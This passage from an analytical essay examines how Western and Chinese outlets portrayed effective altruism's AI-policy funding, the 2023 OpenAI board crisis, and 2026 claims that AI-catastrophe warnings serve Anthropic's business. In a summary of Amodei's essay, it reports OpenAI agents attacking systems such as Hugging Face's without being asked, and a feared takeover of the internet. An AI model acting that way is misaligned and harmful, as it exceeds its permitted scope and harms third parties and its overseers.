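Within weeks, other American writers had made the story harsher. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), in *Fortune*, said Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Bordelon had quoted a critic who found it all "kind of hidden", but he had also found several of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) went further than *Politico*, which had written that the network was "potentially" benefiting top AI companies. The blog post said Open Philanthropy was "clearly" pushing an agenda to raise the profits of Silicon Valley incumbents and investors, and was laundering the money through Horizon.

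Five web searches in Chinese found no translation of Bordelon's *Politico* article and no Chinese article that cites it. Like the searches on FTX, they returned only English pages, so a translation may well exist. It is therefore also unclear whether Chinese writers took the story from *Politico* or from one of the harsher retellings.

A looser version of this view had appeared in Chinese by November 2026. In the 硅谷101 interview published by 钛媒体, the journalist Afra says that effective altruism's money and people have brought it into contact with policy and national-security circles in Washington. Afra says some traditional think tanks there can hardly find qualified AI policy analysts because able young people go to organisations that effective altruists fund. Afra also describes The Curve, a conference on frontier AI where people from Washington and Congress meet people from Silicon Valley,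 and thinks such meetings have real influence.

Afra and Bordelon agree that the money has bought expertise and access, but they differ on how. Bordelon, in *Politico*, describes a funder placing people in offices where legislators write laws. Afra describes a new PhD who wants to study the economics of AI and finds that the safety field offers more posts, good pay and great freedom. Nobody tells the researcher what to conclude, but after meeting believers every day, many come to share their worries, or become "safety-pilled", as Afra puts it in English. Afra adds that anyone who follows ordinary news would now end up with much the same worries.

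Afra's account of Washington omits *Politico*'s most damaging claim. It names no fellowship or senator and doesn't suggest that the think tanks exist to protect OpenAI or Anthropic. Afra says the effective altruists' only agenda is to keep AI from becoming uncontrollable, but worries that a movement with so much money may start deciding which problems are important instead of discovering which ones are. Venkatasubramanian had a similar worry in 2023.

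Later that month a harsher version appeared on NetEase (网易), a large Chinese portal that carries articles from outside accounts, as 网易's *深扒Anthropic如何把“造福全人类”做成华盛顿生意* (2026) ("Digging into how Anthropic turned 'benefiting all humanity' into a Washington business"). Two days later the same account posted the fifth part of 心智观察所's series on the company, 网易's *起底Anthropic（五）远渡重洋的“好奇宝宝”* (2026) ("The 'curious child' who crossed the ocean"), with "Washington", "Clark" and "Dario" among its keywords. Here Anthropic takes the place that Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy held in Bordelon's article. The change matters because it is scandalous for a charity to lobby on a company's behalf, but ordinary for a company to lobby for itself.

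### The Trump administration's campaign

American critics of the network changed too. In 2023 most of those Bordelon quoted wanted tougher rules on the harms AI was already causing and feared that talk of extinction would crowd them out. By 2025 the loudest critics wanted fewer rules of any kind. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed AI's unpopularity on a $1 billion effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

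The administration took up this theme in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and other AI leaders had called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Trump had called the whole danger from AI "a hoax". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology". Forlini quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary, accusing effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Within days, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described this as an organised social media campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

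The following week, a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for the news site Axios and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo, so it is not an official policy paper. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and calls the family's ties to it, including Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot".

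*Politico* had cited that marriage three years earlier as evidence of a possible conflict of interest. The memo uses it to help portray Dario Amodei as a founder of the movement, which he was not. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. Curi and Caputo's sources give a simpler explanation, that Trump's surrogates target Dario Amodei because his politics and focus on safety make him an easy foil. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for AI development to slow, and funding from the movement's donors does not explain why all of them did.

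Forlini suggests two other reasons for the campaign. One is that the administration fears that regulation would let China catch up, and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI shares had pushed up. The other is that attacking an unfamiliar, mostly left-leaning movement is easier than arguing with a worried public. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, which suggests that the campaign had not persuaded them.

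The fuller charge of conspiracy came from outside the government. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student-run *Stanford Review*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The network Wang describes includes political action committees as well as the philanthropies and research groups of 2023. Movements that want a law usually plan and pay for a campaign, and planning alone doesn't make a campaign improper. The charge would be serious if the funders had hidden their part or paid people to say things they didn't believe.

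Peter Singer, the philosopher whose ideas helped to start the movement, answered the Department of War directly in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He pointed out that donors following GiveWell had sent $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good reply to the charge that effective altruists care more about shrimp than about people, but it does not address the movement's spending on AI policy, which has different aims.

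### What Chinese readers learned of the campaign

硅谷101's introduction gives Chinese readers the slogan but little of the argument behind it. It says that supporters of effective altruism had clashed with the "tech right" (科技右翼) over AI safety policy, that the Trump administration had joined in, and that the US government had publicly disowned an idea that still sounded like philosophy. It leaves out Hegseth, Michael and the memo, as well as the administration's main reason, that safety rules would help China. Without that reason, which is surely the most interesting part for readers in China, the quarrel looks like one between American factions over a philosophy.

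The campaign is a problem for the view, held by some Chinese writers, that AI safety is an instrument of American power, because in September 2026 the US government saw AI safety as an obstacle to its power. If Washington used safety warnings to hold other countries back, its officials would hardly call those warnings a hoax and the people who issue them a danger to the US military. The adviser who wrote the memo also accuses effective altruists of favouring foreigners over Americans. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that because the administration treats American primacy in technology as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of AI as strategically dangerous.

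This view fits the Biden years better. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that effective altruist think tanks had easy access to the Biden White House and used it to push a hawkish line on China that treated AI as the new arms race. Bordelon's findings partly support this. Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of CSET, and CSET's founding director went on to run technology and national-security policy in the White House. Some of the money given to make AI safer therefore went to people whose job was also to keep the United States ahead.

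Biden's officials took advice from the network and Trump's denounce it, but both administrations wanted America to lead in AI. A Chinese writer could reasonably say that American officials support or attack AI safety depending on whether it serves that aim. The officials' behavior does not show that the researchers or their donors set out to serve American power.

### Whose lobby is larger

In American law, lobbying means trying to influence officials directly on behalf of a client or employer, and most of what Bordelon described in October 2023 did not fit that definition. But the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. Each paid nearly $100,000 for lobbying between October and December, a small sum for Washington. By 2024, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the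 investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a rival effort that led some lawmakers to soften their warnings about AI.

The Center for AI Policy's later trouble raising money also fits badly with the idea that billionaires bought a lobby. The centre existed to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws. When it was thirty days from closing, its director, Green-Lowe, appealed to effective altruists for money because the usual donors would not pay to keep it running. One might expect donors intent on buying influence to have kept it open. Perhaps the usual donors thought the centre ineffective, or preferred research to lobbying, but they were clearly not funding everyone who lobbied for their cause.

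The industry's advantage is clearest in election spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), has raised more than $140 million from AI investors and executives who oppose strict rules. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, by contrast, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Its total is harder to establish than that of Leading the Future because, as a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors, while Leading the Future does.

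Anthropic's gift gives the critics a better case than they had in 2023, when they had to infer a company's interest from marriages, board seats and an investment. An AI company is now openly paying to elect politicians who would regulate its industry. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, but it also has a stake in them, and Raji's question about who can best afford to comply applies to it directly.

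Which side appears to spend more depends on what counts as lobbying. The industry's known spending on elections is well above that of the safety donors. The safety donors stand out in research funding. The grants to CSET and RAND that Bordelon listed come to about four-fifths of Leading the Future's total, and Coefficient Giving now spends more than that total on AI safety every year. The two kinds of spending have different effects, however, since a think-tank grant can shape for years how officials understand a problem, while a campaign advertisement can frighten a legislator before the next vote.

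Money is a poor measure of influence. In *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, cainhillier notes that research has found no clear evidence that interest groups that spend more are more likely to succeed. One example is a June 2026 congressional race in Manhattan, described in a headline on Fortune's *Political donations* page as a $27 million "proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose winner "told them both to get lost".

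## The view that ideology caused the OpenAI board crisis

The advisers Open Philanthropy funded in Washington could only make recommendations, but two people with links to effective altruism had real power at OpenAI because they sat on its board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after almost the entire staff had threatened to leave.

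Many commentators blamed ideology. They argued that directors who believed AI could wipe out humanity had removed a successful chief executive and nearly destroyed an $86 billion company, and that this showed what such people do with power. The company did nearly fall apart, but later evidence suggests the directors acted mostly out of distrust of Altman, although some of that distrust concerned safety.

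### The five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Research proved expensive, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. The non-profit's board kept control of the whole company and had a duty to put the mission ahead of the investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by November 2023 but had no board seat.

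Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders without shares. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who also worked part-time for RAND, was active in effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at the think tank CSET and had once worked for its main funder, Open Philanthropy. The Daily Beast notes that she replaced Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the board after Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

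Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but gave no example. It also removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned the same day. *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?* ("Chief executive dismissed, staff in revolt, Microsoft steps in: what happened at OpenAI?"; Confino, 2023) cites a report that Microsoft's executives learned of the decision one minute before the public.

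The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She immediately began trying to bring Altman back, and that Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, starting with Murati. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

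The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let employees sell outside investors some of their rights to future profits, and Confino points out that Altman's departure put the sale at risk. The revolt is therefore weak evidence of whether the directors had good reasons. On 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

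### How Western writers blamed effective altruism

American writers were citing effective altruism as a cause before the crisis was over. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published on the Monday, noted that two companies founded by men called Sam had imploded a year apart and that both had links to the movement. As evidence, he cited McCauley's and Toner's ties to it. The article is less confident than its headline, since Roberts did not know whether Sutskever, who had reportedly led the dismissal, belonged to the movement, and he conceded that it was hard to tell how much the movement had contributed. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and wrote that the board had "torched $80B of value" if this was really an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Others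 who took up the idea tended to drop Armstrong's "if".

The summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI* (2023) presented Altman's dismissal as a sign of effective altruism's influence and his return as a sign of its limits. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, published by CEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, traced the board's worries about safety to the movement's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. Solana's *OpenAI, the Complete Story* promised a breakdown of "the cult that caused it".

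The most damaging remark came from a sympathetic donor, Jaan Tallinn, who told the news site Semafor that the crisis had exposed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism, and that the world should not rely on them. He was criticising an arrangement in which a company's safety depended on a few directors whom the staff and investors could force out. Critics could quote the remark as an admission of fault, but someone who fears AI could also take it as an argument for AI laws.

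By January, Fortune (2024) was describing FTX and OpenAI as two of effective altruism's "corporate champions" and treating each company's failure as the movement's own. The description fits FTX much better than OpenAI. FTX's founder said he was earning money to give away, while at OpenAI two of the six directors had links to the movement and the dismissed chief executive did not share its caution.

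Other Western writers drew the opposite lesson. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the non-profit had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said the board had failed the institution but asked whether it had a point. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* treated the supposed battle between effective altruists and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, as a media story about the crisis.

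### Chinese accounts from November 2023

Fortune's Chinese site, 财富中文网, published two translations that week, each with the English text below it. One was Confino's article from 22 November, which offered two possible causes, a conflict of interest over Altman's other ventures and a difference of philosophy, and linked some directors to "the effective altruism movement". The translator, 刘进龙 (Liu Jinlong), wrote 利他主义运动, "the altruism movement". Without "effective", the phrase no longer identifies a specific movement. A Chinese reader would not have known what to search for, and would have learned only that some directors, like the disgraced Sam Bankman-Fried, believed in altruism.

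A day later the site used the correct term, 有效利他主义, in an article about the investor Marc Andreessen (财富中文网, 2023). The article was a translation of *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023), which presented the crisis as a fight between accelerationists and "doomers" (末日论者). The translation omits two paragraphs. In one, Lichtenberg explained that OpenAI's founders had deliberately made it a non-profit, partly because they feared that Google would monopolise AI. In the other, he quoted an anonymous accelerationist, "Beff Jezos", who accused effective altruists of having planned all along to infiltrate companies. Chinese readers therefore missed both the harshest accusation against the movement and the best explanation of why a board might put safety before profit.

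The translator also changed the meaning of a threat by accident. Matt Parlmer, an American manufacturer whose post Andreessen had shared, warned doomers that everyone was now ready to throw them out of "polite sane person company", meaning the society of reasonable people. The translator took "company" to mean a business (公司), so in the Chinese version he warns that respectable firms will get rid of them.

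The fullest Chinese account from that weekend is an article that Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reposted without naming the author or the original publisher. The writer puts "coup" (政变) in quotation marks when describing the dismissal and attributes the word to Altman's supporters. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), published by the American journalism review CJR, calls the dismissal a coup without quotation marks or attribution, although the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman.

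Coinlive's writer divides OpenAI into a "non-profit faction" (非盈利派) under Sutskever, which put safety first, and a "profit faction" (赢利派) under Altman, which had just launched a shop for customised versions of ChatGPT. The article mentions McCauley's part in effective altruism and Toner's former job at Open Philanthropy. It also includes details of more interest in China: Toner had lived in Beijing and studied the Chinese AI industry, and her think tank influenced policy on AI and US-China rivalry. The writer does not build a theory on these biographical details. He or she reports complaints that the directors were inexperienced and had told neither Microsoft nor the other investors, and hopes that OpenAI's unusual structure will last. Roberts took the same details about McCauley and Toner as bad news for the effective altruism movement.

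Two individuals wrote about the crisis in similar terms on 19 November. *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023), first posted on the question-and-answer site Zhihu (知乎), focuses on OpenAI's shortage of computing power. Its author had heard that Altman's side wanted more chips to serve ChatGPT's users, while Sutskever's wanted them for training GPT-5 and for safety research. Such a quarrel is believable and could arise in any company short of chips. However, the post wrongly says that the board included "investor representatives".

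In *OpenAI:效率与安全的艰难抉择* (2023) ("OpenAI: the hard choice between efficiency and safety"), the other writer, a blogger, describes first assuming that capital had forced Altman out, then deciding overnight that the most likely cause was "an anti-capital force". The blogger thought Sutskever and Murati had acted because the new products betrayed OpenAI's promise of safe AI. The blogger guessed at Murati's involvement months before it became widely known, but the guess doesn't explain why she then led the effort to bring Altman back.

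Chinese writers have often called the affair a 宫斗, or palace intrigue, a term associated with television dramas about scheming courtiers. The term treats the crisis as a contest of personalities, but the writers on Coinlive, Zhihu and the blog all saw a conflict between business and mission. The clearest account of the crisis as a conflict between altruists (or doomers) and accelerationists came from a translated American article. The Chinese service of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle also described a conflict between two schools of thought about AI. Searches in Chinese for November and December 2023 found little else, and only the two texts on 财富中文网 come from an identifiable mainland outlet, so these texts can't show how the mainland press as a whole interpreted the crisis.

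### Why the directors acted

Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman alone. The board had six members, so they needed four votes, which meant winning over D'Angelo and one of the three insiders. According to Coinlive, D'Angelo wanted to keep OpenAI from becoming another technology giant, a goal that doesn't depend on believing in AI catastrophe. Sutskever, who cast the deciding vote, did fear what advanced AI might do and led a team working on how to control it, but his case to the other directors was about Altman's honesty.

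The journalist Karen Hao (郝珂灵) reconstructed that case in her book on OpenAI, from more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. In November 2026, the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retold it in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* ("How did a chief executive dismissed over 'lack of trust' return to the board?"). By this account, Murati told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. Murati and Sutskever had agreed on how to divide work between Sutskever and another research leader, and she had asked Altman to keep to the agreement, but he then told the other research leader something else.

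Toner had the closest links to effective altruism of any director, but at this stage she proposed keeping Altman for another year, setting him specific goals and reviewing his performance after twelve months. Sutskever objected because he thought Altman would meet the goals and go on managing in the same way. If ideology had driven the dismissal, one would expect Toner to have pressed hardest for it.

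Matters then reached a crisis over a paper Toner had co-written comparing AI companies' conduct. She and her co-authors wrote that the release of ChatGPT had increased the pressure on competitors, while Anthropic had held back Claude, but they also praised OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4. Altman was angry and told Sutskever that Toner should leave the board and that another director agreed. Sutskever asked that director, who denied having said so and had not read the paper. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information have an obvious reason to worry about a discrepancy like this, whatever they believe about AI.

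They also had a reason to hurry. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the six seats, and the directors had been unable to agree on new members. If Toner had left, the insiders would have held three of five seats and could have filled the vacancies themselves. Altman seems to have counted on Sutskever's vote. Once Sutskever changed sides, the outsiders had a four-to-two majority, but they could not be sure of keeping it, which explains much of the secrecy.

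*November 2023 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO* (2023), a digest of press reports, summarises one in which OpenAI executives told Sutskever that the paper was not the real reason for removing a director, and that they wanted to improve the company's "independence" from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's conviction earlier that month had made the connection an embarrassment. If the report is right, the movement's bad reputation helped to start the crisis, but this does not show that its beliefs did.

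Shear, whom the directors had chosen, wrote within a day of his appointment that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. This is useful evidence because Shear was worried about AI himself and might have been expected to welcome a dismissal on grounds of safety. The Daily Beast reports that he had said he would cut the pace of AI development from "a 10 to a two".

The law firm WilmerHale reached the same conclusion in March 2024, after reviewing more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's new board. It found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders have had little way to check the finding, and the new board had an interest in closing the matter.

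In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had lied to other directors in trying to push her out, and that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Candour and safety are hard to separate in the last complaint, because a board cannot judge whether a product is safe without knowing what checks the company made.

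More evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. His 52-page memo to the outside directors accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. But much of his material came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. The memo is good evidence of why the directors acted but weaker evidence that every charge in it was true.

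Murati's testimony combines the two explanations. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman once told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Under oath, Murati said he had not been telling the truth. She now runs a competing company, so she isn't a neutral witness. But she had helped to bring Altman back, and it would be odd to dismiss her complaint as the work of an effective altruist. That May, the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case concerned OpenAI's move away from its original form, and the verdict did not settle why the board had dismissed Altman.

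### What is left of the case against ideology

Sutskever's deposition also contains the best evidence for the critics. He recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission, which an ordinary director would be unlikely to say. He also testified that the board discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. To a critic, this would look like the board handing the company to people who shared its ideology.

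However, Toner's remark has a basis in OpenAI's own rules. The non-profit's directors owed their duty to humanity, not to the investors. Altman had helped create this structure, and Coinlive's writer says that he and Brockman became victims of their own design. But the remark fails as a practical judgement. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and built the same systems without a non-profit board above them. A director who cared only about AI risk should have seen that as a bad result.

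Belief in catastrophe may also have made the directors less forgiving, since someone who thinks a product could kill everyone will tolerate less evasion from the person in charge of it. No document can rule this out, but people with different outlooks made the same complaints. According to 中国企业家杂志, Dario Amodei and several colleagues had separately taken their doubts about Altman to the board in 2020, before Toner joined it. They objected to how fast he wanted to release models, how little say they had in decisions, and a Microsoft deal that gave away more than he had told them.

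The company nearly collapsed mostly because the directors managed Altman's removal badly. They told almost nobody in advance, because they feared that Altman would stop them, and they never asked him to answer the charges. They assumed that Murati could keep the company running and that OpenAI's reputation would attract a good successor. Two hours after the announcement, Sutskever told an all-staff meeting that he could not give details. This silence also helps explain the Western coverage, since reporters who could not learn what Altman had done had little to write about except the directors' beliefs.

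### Later Chinese accounts

No Chinese outlet appears to have corrected its own version from 2023, but the later articles give a different account. 中国企业家杂志 describes the months before the dismissal in detail without mentioning effective altruism, and identifies Toner only as an independent director. Jensen Huang's resignation as head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just made the subject topical again (he returned within two weeks). The magazine invites business readers to ask what their own companies depend on a leader for and how well they have prepared for that leader's departure.

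In June 2026, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) ("OpenAI's former technology chief recalls Altman's dismissal") reported an interview Murati gave at a Bloomberg conference. She said that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if Altman had not returned. The article calls this the clearest explanation so far of a "boardroom power struggle" (董事会权力斗争), although Murati was explaining why Altman had to return, not why the board dismissed him. It reduces her sworn testimony to a remark that she had some concerns about how he led the company, and omits the safety review he allegedly tried to skip. It does include a line from Toner's deposition, that Murati had been watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the one who decided it.

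## The view that warnings of AI catastrophe are a business

In September 2026, the charge that people who warn of AI catastrophe make money from doing so spread on social media and soon reached Chinese readers. Critics of OpenAI's old board, by contrast, had thought its directors believed too strongly in catastrophe. The fullest version of the new charge holds that a rise in Anthropic's value enriches donors who fund AI safety groups, and that the groups' warnings in turn help Anthropic. Parts of this loop are real, but most of the known links between Dustin Moskovitz's money and METR, the evaluator at the centre of the dispute, are indirect. There is also little sign that frightening people makes Anthropic more valuable.

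Two warnings from inside Anthropic set off the dispute. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the company, where he had worked for at most a few months after about three years at OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development across the industry. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to go public. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) noted that it was pursuing a valuation of $2 trillion, while Sam Altman had called a listing of OpenAI "ill-advised". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion.

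### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about that summer, AI had been improving much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

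His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic promised to do this at once, and Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

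Amodei acknowledged that warnings like his lead people to accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He also wrote, in a sentence useful to his critics, that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to go public. Karpf's main objection, that an industry should not police itself, holds even if Amodei is sincere.

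### Bass's argument, link by link

Kevin Bass posted his "audit" two days after Amodei's essay. Bass argues that the money runs in a circle:

1. Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic early.
2. He put them into Good Ventures, where they now make up most of the portfolio.
3. Good Ventures pays for most of the safety organisations that Bass calls the "Anthropic Network", so it can give them more as the shares rise.
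4. METR relies on organisations in this network for its money, and Amodei proposes METR as an independent evaluator of Anthropic.
5. The same funders support the Tarbell Center, which trains and pays journalists who cover AI. Their articles appear in *TIME*, *Science*, The Verge and elsewhere.
6. The articles alarm the public, which then wants more evaluation and regulation. This gives METR more power and helps Anthropic, so the shares rise again.

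"They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem," Bass writes. He also argues that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail with it, so nobody in the network can let Anthropic fail.

Bass blames "structural financial incentives", so the argument doesn't depend on a secret plan or on anyone being dishonest. This makes it more interesting than most accusations of conspiracy, but also harder to test, because opposite findings would both fit it. Bass can say that METR is protecting the shares if it reports that Anthropic's models are safe, or feeding the alarm if it reports that they are dangerous.

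A more careful version appeared ten days before Bass's post. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget would rise and fall with those valuations. Stan's example was Redwood Research, a non-profit that had helped investigate OpenAI's rogue agents and had a $36 million grant from Coefficient. This version applies to OpenAI's future donors as much as to Anthropic's, and it makes no claim about journalists or hype.

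### What the shares are worth

According to ifanr, *Forbes* estimated that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth about $500 million in early 2025, and he owned less than 0.8% of the company. These figures are consistent, because if 0.8% was worth $500 million, the whole company was worth $62.5 billion, close to the $61.5 billion at which investors valued it that March. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which would make a 0.8% stake worth $7.72 billion, about fifteen times the *Forbes* estimate.

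But $7.72 billion is an upper limit, because Moskovitz owned less than 0.8% of Anthropic to begin with and his percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares. In May, Anthropic sold new investors 6.7% of the company for $65 billion. That round alone would have cut a 0.8% stake to about 0.75%, worth $7.2 billion. Bass's "more than $7.7 billion" treats the upper limit as a minimum. At Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation on its first day of trading, the same calculation gives an upper limit of $14 billion.

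It is also uncertain whether Good Ventures holds the shares. On the day of the listing, *The New York Times* reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved them to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to say which non-profit, according to the text reproduced by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Bass may have guessed right, but he states as fact something the couple have chosen not to disclose.

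Bass is also wrong to claim that the whole network depends on this one holding. Moskovitz was already rich from Facebook and was paying for AI safety work six years before Anthropic existed. The Anthropic shares did not trade on any exchange until November 2026, so their gains were mostly unrealized when Bass wrote. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over $200 million of the money it directed that year came from donors other than Good Ventures. If Anthropic failed, AI safety groups would lose a very large amount of expected funding, but many would keep their current funding.

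### QbitAI's version

QbitAI retold the story on 16 September in 梦瑶 (2026), which Sina also carried. The headline, *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出，炒作焦虑为IPO圈钱！难怪仇视DeepSeek开源*, means roughly "The hidden hand of capital behind Anthropic's 'AI doom' exposed: hyping anxiety to rake in money for its IPO! No wonder it hates DeepSeek's open source". 梦瑶 (Mengyao) writes in the style of celebrity gossip, calling each of Bass's points a "melon" (瓜), Chinese slang for a scandal that onlookers enjoy. She describes the angry users who dig into Anthropic as Silicon Valley's "Chaoyang masses", after the residents of a Beijing district who are famous for tipping off the police.

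梦瑶 starts with Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against the American housing market inspired the film *The Big Short*. Burry called the AI companies' appeals for a slowdown self-serving and gave four reasons. He did not accept that current models were dangerous enough to need one. He argued that a general slowdown would benefit the companies already ahead, and that saying "we are so powerful that we may be dangerous" helps create the hype a share sale needs. He also said that if the models stopped improving, the companies could claim that they had slowed down on purpose.

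The article's claims are more qualified than its headline. Bass calls his feedback loop "an objective fact", but 梦瑶 writes that he "suspects" (怀疑) it and that it "may exist" (可能存在). 梦瑶 also adds a caveat missing from Bass's post: METR takes no money directly from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. But the article omits the size of Moskovitz's stake and the fact that he has given it away, so a reader could easily conclude that he is getting richer from the fear he funds.

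DeepSeek, the Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, appears only in the headline and in one line near the end. 梦瑶 gives no example of Anthropic's supposed hatred of DeepSeek and quotes neither Burry nor Bass on the subject, so the link seems to be QbitAI's own addition. 梦瑶 could have supported it by arguing that free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones and that strict safety rules might stop DeepSeek from releasing its best work. Without that argument, the headline just gives Chinese readers a domestic company to support.

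Most of the article lists what Anthropic was doing while Amodei called for restraint. The company had raised $65 billion in May, promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over the next ten years, and planned to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion a year. 梦瑶 explains that the last figure assumes Anthropic captures all of every market it enters.

### ifanr's version

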